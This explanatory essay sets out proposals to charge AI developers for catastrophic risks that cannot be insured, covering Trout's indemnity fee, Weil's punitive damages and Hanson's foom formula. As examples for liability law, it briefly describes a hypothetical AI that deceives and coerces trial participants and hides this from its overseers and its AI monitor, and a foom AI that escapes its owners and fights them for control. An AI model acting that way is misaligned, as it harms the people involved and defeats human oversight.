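# Charging AI developers in advance for catastrophic risks that cannot be insured

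## Why some AI losses would go unpaid, and what a charge in advance is

A charge in advance is a payment that a government collects from a company for running a risk, whether or not harm occurs. Its size depends on the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its cost. Some researchers in law and economics want governments to collect such charges from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

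An AI system might cause damage on a scale that courts do not normally deal with. It might help someone design and release a new virus, or disable a power grid, or act outside its developer's control. A company that injures people ordinarily pays them damages, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care, but this assumes that the company has the money. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so severe that compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, the threat of damages is weakest for the catastrophes that make up most of the expected harm.

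### External costs

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it, who are not compensated. In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published 1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou called such effects "uncharged disservices". His examples include rabbits that stray from a landowner's game preserve onto a neighbour's fields, and factory smoke in a large town, which damages buildings and vegetables and raises everyone's bills for laundry and lighting. Because the factory owner does not pay for this damage, he makes more smoke than he would if he had to.

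Pigou wrote that the state could close this gap by taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidizing those that help them. His examples included the special taxes on alcohol in nearly all countries and the British petrol duty, which funded the roads that motorists were wearing out. Economists now use the term "Pigouvian charge" for a charge equal to the cost an activity imposes on others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, because developers keep the gains from working at the frontier while the danger falls on society and later generations.

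A tax is only one way to make a business bear the costs it imposes on others. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, criticised the standard view, in which most economists would either make a factory owner liable for smoke damage or tax him an equivalent amount. Liability has a practical advantage here, which the legal economist Steven Shavell (2010) illustrates with oil tankers in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. The expected harm from a tanker depends on the strength of its hull, the training of its crew, and the fisheries and beaches along its route. The state would have to estimate all of that for every ship to set the right tax, but it can impose liability by measuring only the harm from spills that happen. The shipowner, who knows the hull and the crew, estimates the expected harm himself.

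There is a good case for relying on liability where it works. The argument for charging AI developers in advance starts with cases where liability does not work.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Lawyers sometimes keep the term for people with no assets at all, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses it for anyone who would fall short by any amount, which is the useful sense for large companies. Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. He would lose everything in either case, so the other $70,000 of harm has no effect on what he does.

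Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *H* the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)H*. A firm whose assets *A* are less than *H*, and which considers only its average result, minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead. Each further dollar of care is worth less to the firm than to society, so the firm takes too little. In Shavell's model, a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

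The firm may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose at most $100 million.

This result holds under strict liability, where a firm pays whenever it causes harm. The shortfall in care is smaller under the negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless. A firm that takes proper care then avoids liability completely, which can make the care worthwhile even for a firm that could not have paid the full damages.

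People and firms with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause also have less reason to buy insurance against it. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium goes toward liability he would never have had to bear. The state can make insurance compulsory, and if premiums equal expected losses, firms will take up only the activities that are worth their risks. Compulsory insurance also makes firms careful if insurers can observe their precautions and adjust premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, a fully covered firm has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which could lose its own assets.

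Another remedy is to let a firm operate only if it has enough assets to pay for the losses it causes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts that such rules can improve decisions about risk, but warns that they may shut out firms that ought to operate. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but where an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. An owner willing to pay $100,000 for the risk ought to be able to run the plant, even if he could never pay the millions. A charge in advance could work in such cases because a company can often afford the expected loss even when it could not afford the actual one.

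Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the analysis to AI. He cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic, and suggests that an AI-enabled attack could cause greater losses than either. He argues that no single developer could pay for a sufficiently bad event, so developers have too little reason to prevent one and victims would not be fully compensated.

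### The uncovered remainder

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss in a given year. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The developer can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. The difference of $950 million is the expected uncovered remainder, the part of the expected loss that neither the developer nor an insurer would pay.

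In general the expected uncovered remainder is

*p × (H − A)*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, and *A* what the firm and its insurers can pay between them. If *A* is as large as *H*, the remainder is zero. Where several harms are possible, one works it out for each and adds the results. *A* ought to mean what would be left for victims after the disaster, and a company's stock market value the day before is probably a generous guess at that.

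This gap affects which safety measures a developer will buy. Suppose a measure costs the developer $100 million a year and halves the risk. It reduces society's expected loss by $500 million, five times its cost, but reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so a developer that cares only about money would turn it down. If the developer also had to pay a charge equal to the expected uncovered loss, the measure would cut that charge from $950 million to $475 million. The developer would then save $500 million in total by spending $100 million, so it would buy the measure.

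That last step works only if the charge falls when the developer becomes safer. In one version of Shavell's 2010 model, the state cannot observe precautions, and the tax depends only on how much of the activity a firm undertakes. A firm that faces only this tax takes no precautions. It does limit its activity to a level that suits the danger, which helps, but much less than one would hope.

If the state charged the whole expected loss, *p × H*, and left liability in place, the developer would be charged twice for the harm it already expects to pay for through the courts. In the example, that amount is $50 million, so a charge of $1 billion would bring the developer's total to $1.05 billion for a risk that costs society $1 billion. The excess is only 5% because the loss is far larger than the firm could pay. It is much greater for harms the firm can afford. A 1% risk of a $10 billion accident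 has an expected cost of $100 million, and a developer that can pay for the accident in full already bears that whole cost through liability. A further charge of $100 million would double the price of the risk and discourage work whose benefits exceed its costs. The state could avoid this by charging *p × H* and abolishing liability, but then someone would have to estimate the risk of even ordinary accidents beforehand, which liability makes unnecessary.

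Shavell reaches the matching result for taxes and liability used together: injurers who are sued should pay for all the harm, and the tax should equal only the expected harm that liability leaves uncorrected. In his model, liability falls short because injurers may escape suit when harm is hard to trace to them. He leaves out injurers with too few assets to pay, to keep the model simple, so his proof does not strictly cover the AI case, though the logic carries over fairly easily. Both problems can also occur together. If victims of the trillion-dollar loss could sue the right developer only half the time, the developer's expected payment would fall to $25 million and the remainder would rise to $975 million.

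### Three classes of loss

A charge might deter, by giving the developer a reason to lower the risk, or compensate, by providing money for victims. A tax that goes into the general budget can deter without compensating anyone, because, as Faivre and Cen point out, tax revenue reaches the people harmed only if the law reserves it for them, as it does with a dedicated fund. A relief fund financed from ordinary taxes pays victims but does not deter developers. How much a charge can deter or compensate depends on the size of the loss.

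Some losses are too large for one firm to cover but could be shared among many. In the example, a disaster on the scale of Katrina would bankrupt the developer and leave $75 billion unpaid, which a group of companies or insurers might well be able to cover. Friedman would have the other frontier developers pay the excess after the event, each in proportion to its riskiness. A charge in advance could similarly pool money beforehand in a dedicated fund. For losses of this size, the charge can both deter risk-taking and compensate victims.

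Other losses are too big for the insurance market. Insurers can pay for house fires because few houses burn in any one year. A catastrophe that strikes everywhere at once could bring more claims than they can pay, and if it has never happened before, they have no record from which to set a premium. The US government already acts as insurer of last resort for some risks. It reinsures terrorism risk and indemnifies the operators of nuclear plants, as Trout (2024) recounts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Trout adds that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster, so the public carries much of this risk with or without a formal scheme.

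A charge can still deter developers from taking such risks, but the state would have to fund most of the compensation. At $950 million a year, and ignoring interest, a fund would need 1,000 years to collect the $950 billion that the developer in the example could not pay. Even if the charge is priced perfectly, the fund could be nearly empty when the disaster happens. The government would then have to tax or borrow to pay victims the rest.

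An AI catastrophe could cause extinction, or come close enough that no court or treasury still functioned. Nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it, so a charge could only serve as a deterrent. Trout concedes that governments too are judgment-proof against such risks, and that a government therefore cannot justify the charge as protection for its own finances. The formula becomes simpler, although choosing a figure for *H* is much harder. Nobody would collect anything from the developer afterwards, so *A* is zero, the remainder is the whole of *p × H*, and the worry about charging twice disappears. In the meantime, the revenue is free for other uses, such as the safety research that Trout wants his proposed indemnity fee to support.

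Weil uses "uninsurable" for both of these last two classes. Writing for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, he applies it to risks of harm so large that nobody could in practice enforce a compensation award. It helps to check whether an author who writes of uninsurable risk means a ruined insurance market or the end of the world, because a fund makes some sense only against the first.

### Payments that resemble a risk charge

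A risk charge is most like an insurance premium, which also depends on the probability and size of a loss and is paid whether or not anything goes wrong. But an insurer agrees to pay claims up to a limit in exchange for the premium, while a developer may get nothing in return for a risk charge. In the formula, insurance counts toward *A*. If the developer in the example took out $10 billion of cover, *A* would rise to $60 billion and the expected uncovered remainder would fall to $940 million. The indemnity fee falls between a premium and a risk charge, because in return the government takes over liability above what the developer can bear.

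A fee that funds a regulator depends on what the regulator spends, which need not be related to expected harm. Faivre and Cen give the example of American tobacco companies, whose user fees help pay for their supervision by the Food and Drug Administration. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement and standards agency, at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million of it for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A $950 million charge on one developer would be about seventeen times that $55 million. A levy that raised only $55 million to pay for inspectors may be well worth having, but it would do little to change how a large developer weighs a catastrophic risk.

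A fine punishes a developer for breaking a rule, so a developer that breaks no rule owes no fine, however dangerous its work. A risk charge applies to lawful activity and implies no wrongdoing. According to Faivre and Cen, critics of corrective taxes object that firms may simply pay and carry on. That would be a failure for a fine, but it is acceptable for a risk charge if the price is right and society is willing to let the activity continue at that price. A charge is the wrong tool for someone who thinks a given training run should not happen at any price.

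A tax meant to share the profits of AI is based on how much a developer earns, not on how much danger it creates. Faivre and Cen note that corporate income taxes do not distinguish socially beneficial gains from harmful ones, and neither do current proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a sovereign wealth fund. Under a pure profits tax, a careful developer with large profits pays heavily, while a reckless one that has not yet made a profit pays nothing. Under a risk charge, the reckless developer would owe more.

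## The case for a fee paid before each training run

In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed that a government charge AI developers a fee before each large training run, the computation that produces a new model. He revised the plan in July 2025. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would base this indemnity fee on probabilities from a survey that pays experts and developers to answer honestly.

### How the program would work

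The program would cover only the top layer of a loss. For the layer beneath it, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. He doubts that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would make them do less instead. He leaves uninsurable risks to the government.

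Developers would have to join the program if they trained models above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of computing operations used in training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A government agency would assign a monetary value to each disaster scenario, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts and developers. The resulting fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, so a developer could calculate the fee for a run before deciding whether to start it.

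Suppose the agency estimates the damage from an engineered pandemic at $10 trillion and from a long power grid failure at $1 trillion. In the survey, the estimated probabilities that one training run would cause them are 0.005% and 0.02%. The developer and its insurers could pay $200 billion toward either disaster, which leaves $9.8 trillion and $800 billion uncovered. Multiplying these amounts by the probabilities gives a fee of $490 million for the pandemic and $160 million for the grid, or $650 million in total. The developer can see that three-quarters of its bill comes from the pandemic risk. A safeguard that halved that risk could save it $245 million on a similar run.

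But the safeguard saves that money only if the fee scale accounts for it. If the experts gave one estimate for all runs of a certain size, the fee would work like Shavell's tax on activity alone, which gives firms no reason to take precautions. The experts would have to judge particular developers, or at least particular safeguards. Even then, a developer that invents a new safeguard a month after the survey would pay the old fee until the next one. More frequent surveys would shorten the wait but would make fees harder to predict.

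### Why Trout prefers a fee to damages or a regulator's estimate

Developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as the results of unpublished tests. Trout argues that a survey that includes developers makes better use of this private information than the alternatives, and that a risk-priced fee gives them a clearer signal of which risks they must reduce. The punitive damages Weil proposes would come only after some harm, and developers would have to guess what a court might award.

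In his companion paper on liability and insurance, Trout also argues that courts act only after the event, through slow and expensive lawsuits, and that public agencies have fewer resources than private firms and no profit motive to discipline them. He makes these points in favour of private insurers, but they also count against leaving the whole estimate to a regulator. His own plan still needs a regulator, however, because an agency must value the scenarios.

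He also describes a "winner's curse", in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. The threat of damages has little effect on a company that is sure no disaster will happen, but the company would have to pay the same fee before training whatever it believed. This is probably his best argument for charging in advance. The winner's curse is also a problem for the survey, because the same optimistic developers will be answering it.

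### How the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty

Forecasters are usually rewarded once it is clear who was right. This does not work for a catastrophe that may not happen for a century, or that would leave nobody to pay them. Trout therefore turns to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in *Science* in 2004. It scores each answer by comparing it with the others, without needing to know which one is true.

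Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each option. In a survey on AI risk, the options could be bands of probability, such as "below 0.01%". The information score for choosing option *k* is

*ln (x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)*

where *x̄ₖ* is the share of respondents who chose the option and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) If 30% choose an answer when the average prediction was 15%, everyone who chose it earns ln 2, or about 0.69. If 15% choose it when the average prediction was 30%, they lose the same amount. The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected, which need not be the most common ones.

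Respondents also receive a score for their predictions,

*Σₖ x̄ₖ ln (yₖ / x̄ₖ)*

where *yₖ* is the share that the respondent predicted for option *k*. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. If the two scores have equal weight, the total across all respondents is zero, so one person's gain is another's loss.

Experts do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose experts must choose between "high risk" and "low risk", and all start out thinking it equally likely that 60% of experts privately consider the risk high or that only 20% do. An expert who considers the risk high raises the probability of the 60% case to 75%. She then predicts that 50% will answer "high" (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). An expert who considers the risk low gives the 60% case only a one in three chance and predicts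 about 33%.

The average prediction will lie between 33% and 50%. The first expert thinks 50% is the best forecast, so she expects "high" to be more common than the average prediction. The second expert expects the same of "low". If everyone else is honest, both experts do best by telling the truth. The first can then expect a score of 0.11 for answering "high" and −0.19 for "low", and the second can expect 0.05 for "low" and −0.28 for "high".

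Honesty is each person's best strategy as long as the others are honest too, which game theorists call a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Weaver and Prelec (2013) acknowledge in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that there are other equilibria, in which people need not tell the truth.

### Whether a panel on AI risk would meet the assumptions

Prelec's proof assumes that respondents begin with the same beliefs and update them correctly. Two people with the same opinion should therefore make the same prediction about everyone else. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people do this, and note that predictions vary considerably among people who agree. Much better evidence supports the looser assumption that people who hold an opinion think it is more common than others do. Psychologists have found this pattern in dozens of studies, beginning with one in which students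 said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent".

The theorem also needs enough respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the totals. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the need for a large pool a major drawback. Weaver and Prelec maintain that truth-telling is optimal in expectation even in very small samples. But *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models, cites a 2012 counterexample by Witkowski and Parkes in which three respondents do not all have an incentive to be honest. A government could recruit hundreds of outside experts, so this problem need not rule out the survey as a whole. It is more serious for questions about one company's unpublished safeguards, which only a handful of people could answer well.

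Prelec identified two further conditions that weaken the incentive, and a panel on AI risk could easily meet both. One is public information about how common each opinion is. If everyone in the example knew that exactly 40% of experts considered the risk high, they would all predict 40%, and both answers would score zero. Researchers already publish surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, and the program would add another each round if it published its results. The agency could keep the answers secret, but companies paying hundreds of millions of dollars would want to know where the number came from.

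The other condition is that people give the same answer for different reasons. One expert may choose a 1% band because she fears engineered viruses, and another because he fears that developers will lose control of their systems. Her own opinion is then weaker evidence of how many others will choose that band. Asking about each scenario separately would help, and Trout's program needs separate probabilities anyway.

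### What the experiments found

Weaver and Prelec tested whether the method stops people from lying for money. They showed people a list of names and terms, a third of them made up, and asked which ones they recognized. In the first experiment, some participants could earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The researchers told some participants, including half of those paid per item, that the third of people with the highest truth scores would each receive $25. In the second experiment, the payment per item was 25 cents, and participants saw their earnings after each answer. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognize.

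| Experiment | No special incentive | Paid to claim recognition | Paid by truth score | Paid for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

These are large effects. In a later experiment, 70 people all earned money for claiming to recognize items. Those paid by truth score claimed to recognize 21% of the invented items, compared with 52% for those who had instead signed an oath to tell the truth. Another experiment asked 114 people whether their group should donate $4 per person to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In a real vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. Among those who voted hypothetically but expected payment by truth score, 47% were in favour.

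However, the researchers had deliberately made honesty more profitable. In the first experiment, people who faced both incentives would have gained $4.17 on average by claiming to recognize everything, while the honesty bonus had an expected value of $8.33.

The method had a smaller effect in a much larger test. For *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would contain about 50% tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%, and the 1,822 who could win a 50-cent bonus for a high truth score reported 47%. A similar experiment with dice also found more honest reports, but displaying the scores beside the options made no significant difference. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling people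 that an algorithm was checking their honesty.

Later studies on subjective questions have been less encouraging. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier result in which the method had changed answers to four of seven questions on topics such as torture and free will. They recruited 706 people and registered their analysis in advance. Paying people by their truth score made no significant difference to any of the seven, although one question narrowly missed the threshold (*p* = 0.007006 against a limit of 0.007). People had little reason to lie about free will, so the result applies more to routine opinion surveys than to respondents with money at stake.

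Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose questions on which people do have a reason to lie. They asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements, expecting the method to bring out more admissions, but it brought out fewer. Paying some participants partway through the survey, to build their trust in the method, did not significantly help. Evidence from surveys about the value of public goods is also mixed. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a literature review, describes a study in which the method removed hypothetical bias for only one of the goods tested. It also describes a more promising result from Weaver and Prelec.

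The method can reduce lying when lying earns a few cents or dollars and honesty earns more. None of these experiments involved people whose false answers would save their employers millions.

### Developers' interest in a low estimate

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right. If Trout is correct that successful developers tend to underestimate the risks, their honest answers will lower the fee. Outside experts can also be honestly mistaken. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page describes projects that apply the method to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. Researchers can eventually check the answers in those fields, but they cannot check estimates of the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

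Developers also have a financial reason to lie. The developer in the earlier example owes $950 million a year for a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. Suppose the agency averages the answers of a panel of 100 people, all of whom believe the 0.1% figure, and one of them works for the developer. If he answers zero, the average falls to 0.099% and his employer saves $9.5 million. To remove the financial incentive to lie, the effect on his truth score would have to cost him more than that. If everyone on the panel faced the same stakes, academics would risk losing millions of dollars by answering a questionnaire. The government could cover their losses, but with 100 respondents this might cost about as much as the fee raised.

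Trout's proposal is to discourage lying by paying for honest answers, and including outside experts dilutes the developers' answers. A median would offer more protection than an average. In the example, one false answer would not change the median, although a median also ignores how high the most worried experts' answers are.

Collusion is harder to deal with, because the scoring method can reward it. Suppose developers' employees fill 20 of the 100 places and agree to choose the lowest band. Eight of the 80 outsiders choose it honestly, so it receives 28% of the answers. If the average prediction was 14%, the answer was twice as common as expected, and each colluder earns ln 2 on top of what the employer saves. The honesty theorem does not rule this out, since it applies only to people who expect others to tell the truth.

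Something similar happened in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment. Some participants were paid to claim recognition and had no incentive to be honest. In that group, claiming to know an invented item earned an average information score of +0.23. False claims were surprisingly common, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Outside experts who suspected collusion could predict more answers in the lowest band, which would shrink the colluders' reward. But they would then be forecasting the companies' tactics, which have little to do with the risk.

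Outsiders may have interests of their own. Trout wants the revenue to fund safety research, so a safety researcher on the panel might gain from a high estimate. Safety researchers know the subject well, so this is no reason to exclude them, but they should not be able to set the fee alone.

These safeguards are probably enough to discourage careless answers and small lies, but not to control companies with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. It would be safer to leave developers' own answers out of the calculation and require developers to show their test results to the outside experts. The panel would still get much of the private information that Trout wants, in a form that someone else could check.

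### Spending the revenue on safety research

Safety research is a public good when other developers can use the results. Each company would rather let a rival pay, so together they fund too little. Trout suggests spending fee revenue on it through quadratic financing, a matching scheme in which the public top-up depends on the number of contributors as well as the amount they give. If developer *i* gives *cᵢ* to a project, the project receives

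*F = (Σᵢ √cᵢ)²*

in all. Four gifts of $1 million bring it (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. A single gift of $4 million brings it (√4)², or $4 million, with no top-up.

The formula makes up for the part of the benefit that each donor ignores. Suppose four developers benefit equally from a project. Without matching, each stops giving once another dollar of research is worth less than a dollar to it, even though that research may be worth nearly $4 to the group. Under the formula, when all four give the same amount, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by $4. Each developer then has reason to keep giving until another dollar of research is worth 25 cents to it, or a dollar to the four together, which is the efficient amount for the group.

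The scheme fits well with a risk-priced fee. If safety research lowered their fees by the right amount, developers would account for its public benefit when choosing projects. They would also know which technical problems were keeping their fees high, and their spending would show which research they expected to solve those problems.

But the efficiency result depends on contributors deciding independently, and there are few enough frontier developers that they could coordinate. Suppose four of them each give $4 million to a different favourite project. No project receives a top-up, and the total is $16 million. If each developer instead agrees to give $1 million to each of the four projects, they spend the same amount, but every project receives $16 million. The public pays $48 million of the $64 million total, even if no developer cares about the others' projects. Because the developers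 would be a small group of registered companies, the agency could stop one from posing as several donors, but agreements between real companies would be harder to detect.

The top-ups could also grow quickly. If five developers each gave $50 million to one project, it would receive $1.25 billion, including $1 billion from the fund. That is more than the annual charge in the earlier example. The agency would need to cap matching, and once it reached the cap, the formula would no longer give donors quite the right incentive.

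A more basic problem is that developers would choose which research to fund. They have good reason to fund research that lowers their fees, but little reason to fund research that might show that their models are more dangerous than the panel thought. The survey cannot produce sensible estimates without that second kind of research. Quadratic financing could distribute part of the revenue, while ordinary public grants could pay for independent testing and for research that developers would prefer not to see. Letting universities and charities contribute to the matching scheme would also widen the choice of projects and make collusion harder.

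### What indemnity means when nobody can be paid

Indemnity works in the usual way after a disaster that leaves the courts and the treasury functioning. If the developer's liability were capped at $200 billion and the loss were $1 trillion, the government would pay victims the remaining $800 billion, much as it has promised to do for nuclear accidents.

The promise could be valuable to the developer because, with liability capped and insurers paying up to the cap, the company might survive a trillion-dollar disaster with most of its assets. Trout does not think the cap itself would make developers less careful, because they already cannot lose more than they own. But once insurance and indemnity protect a developer's assets, its financial reason to be careful has to come from the premium and the fee, and a badly priced fee could leave it less careful than before.

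The promise of coverage is empty for extinction, so the developer would get nothing for that part of its fee. That part would be a Pigouvian charge called an insurance premium, and the government would have to justify the amount by the danger alone.

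## The case for charging after harm or a near miss

Gabriel Weil would have courts decide what an AI developer owes only after its system has hurt someone. They would act on near misses, where the harm is small enough to compensate but shows that a much larger one could have happened. The developer would compensate the victims and pay an additional sum, called punitive damages, for the catastrophe it had risked.

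### Why Weil would tax carbon but not AI

Weil worked on climate law before he turned to AI, and he advocated a carbon tax. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains why the same approach suits AI badly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can charge for each tonne, even if economists disagree about the price. Someone whose house floods could hardly sue over climate change, because everyone in the world has contributed to it.

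Weil argues that the reverse is true of AI. Its risk can't be measured in a unit like the tonne. A tax on model size would charge two developers equally for models of the same size, even if one had taken more precautions and its model was much less dangerous. But any harm from an AI system is likely to fall on particular people, who can find out which company built it and sue.

Weil's other argument is about timing. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he accepts that it is very hard to put a figure on a catastrophe that has not happened, but replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such a figure, at least implicitly. A regulator has to settle on one before a system is in use, whereas a jury does so after the system has failed, when the way it failed is evidence of how dangerous it was. He told AXRP that if anyone could measure the danger well enough beforehand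 to tax it, the government could simply permit or forbid each system.

However, Weil limits how this evidence can be used. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that accompanies his 2024 paper, he wants the estimate to reflect what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer trained or deployed the system. Experts should not raise it because the system later hurt someone, or lower it because the company has since withdrawn the system. In the interview he allows some updating but warns against too much. The failure can still show experts which dangers to investigate, and a trial can reveal what the developer knew or ought to have known. This is an advantage over a forecast, but a smaller one than it first seems, because the jury must still estimate the probability as it stood before the event.

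Weil also favors liability because it doesn't require anyone in government to know how to make AI safe. A developer that expects to pay for the risks it takes can add safeguards, do more research or wait six months for better tools, whichever costs it least. A well-priced fee would have the same advantage, so this is an argument against detailed safety rules more than against Trout's plan.

### The clinical trial example

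Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a less capable AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it would do what they wanted, but they could not have been sure that, if it failed, the harm would be this limited.

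In Weil's version, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, and the company pays $2.01 billion altogether.

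The general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

*S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)*

where *N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, *Cₚ* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *Cₜ* is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct. *Eₚ* is an elasticity. It measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1, and if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *Eₐ* is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

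The trial participants all suffered the same kind of injury, so the elasticities cancel out. Each participant's compensation is 1% of the $10 million total, and 1% of $2 billion is $20 million.

### What happens when near misses are unlikely

The company in the example pays $2 billion because a near miss occurred, but it did not know that one would when it was deciding whether to deploy the system. Let *q* be the chance of a near miss. If *q* is 10%, a $2 billion award costs the company only $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. To make the company take the whole $2 billion into account, the court would have to divide the award by *q* and charge $20 billion.

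Weil cites a similar argument that Polinsky and Shavell made about ordinary lawsuits. If an injurer has only a one in ten chance of facing a successful claim, damages should be ten times the harm.

Weil's formula makes this correction if *Cₜ* means expected harm, which is how he defines it. Before deployment, a 10% chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is then a tenth of *Cₜ*, so each receives $200 million and the total is the correct $20 billion. But when Weil explains how a jury would estimate *Cₜ*, he writes that the jury need only work out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That is $10 million, which again gives an award of $2 billion. His clinical trial figures fit this second reading, unless the near miss was certain.

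The first reading is better because Weil's stated goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. But it makes the jury's job harder, because the jury would have to estimate the chance of the near miss as well as the chance of the catastrophe, and an error in either estimate would change the award by billions.

Even a correct award is no use if the developer cannot pay it. The table shows the position of a developer with $50 billion, excluding the $10 million in compensation.

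| Chance of a near miss | Average cost of a fixed $2 billion award | Award after dividing by *q* | Amount the developer can pay | Average cost of the larger award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 4% | $80 million | $50 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |
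| 0.1% | $2 million | $2 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million |

Dividing by *q* works for this developer until the chance of a near miss falls below 4%. A start-up worth $10 billion could not pay the $20 billion award. The award would be small enough for it to pay only if a near miss were at least 20% likely. The judgment-proof problem that punitive damages are meant to avoid therefore returns when near misses are rare or the company is small.

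It also returns when the possible catastrophe is bad enough. In a second version of the example in Weil's post, the system creates a one in a million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss. Even if a near miss were certain, the developer would have to be charged a millionth of that, or $80 billion, which is more than the $50 billion it owns.

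### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested a simpler calculation. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, was thinking of "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thought that for every such disaster there would probably be many similar failures that stopped short, perhaps because the system tried to hide its plans and did not manage it. If owners faced higher damages the closer they came to disaster, they would work to avoid the disaster too. His formula is

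*D = (M + H) × Fᵏ*

where *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. The exponent *k* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it handled a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
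- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Hanson leaves the values of *M* and *F* for others to debate. Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 4. In the clinical trial, a court might find that the system acted as an agent, that it deceived people and that its owner monitored it negligently. Damages would then be $20 million × 4³, or $1.28 billion. If the court also found that the system handled a wide range of tasks, damages would rise to $5.12 billion.

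This formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is its main attraction for Hanson. He is less worried about foom than many people and wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and impose little burden if it is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among those most convinced of the danger, responded that he could see the formula helping if it applied worldwide.

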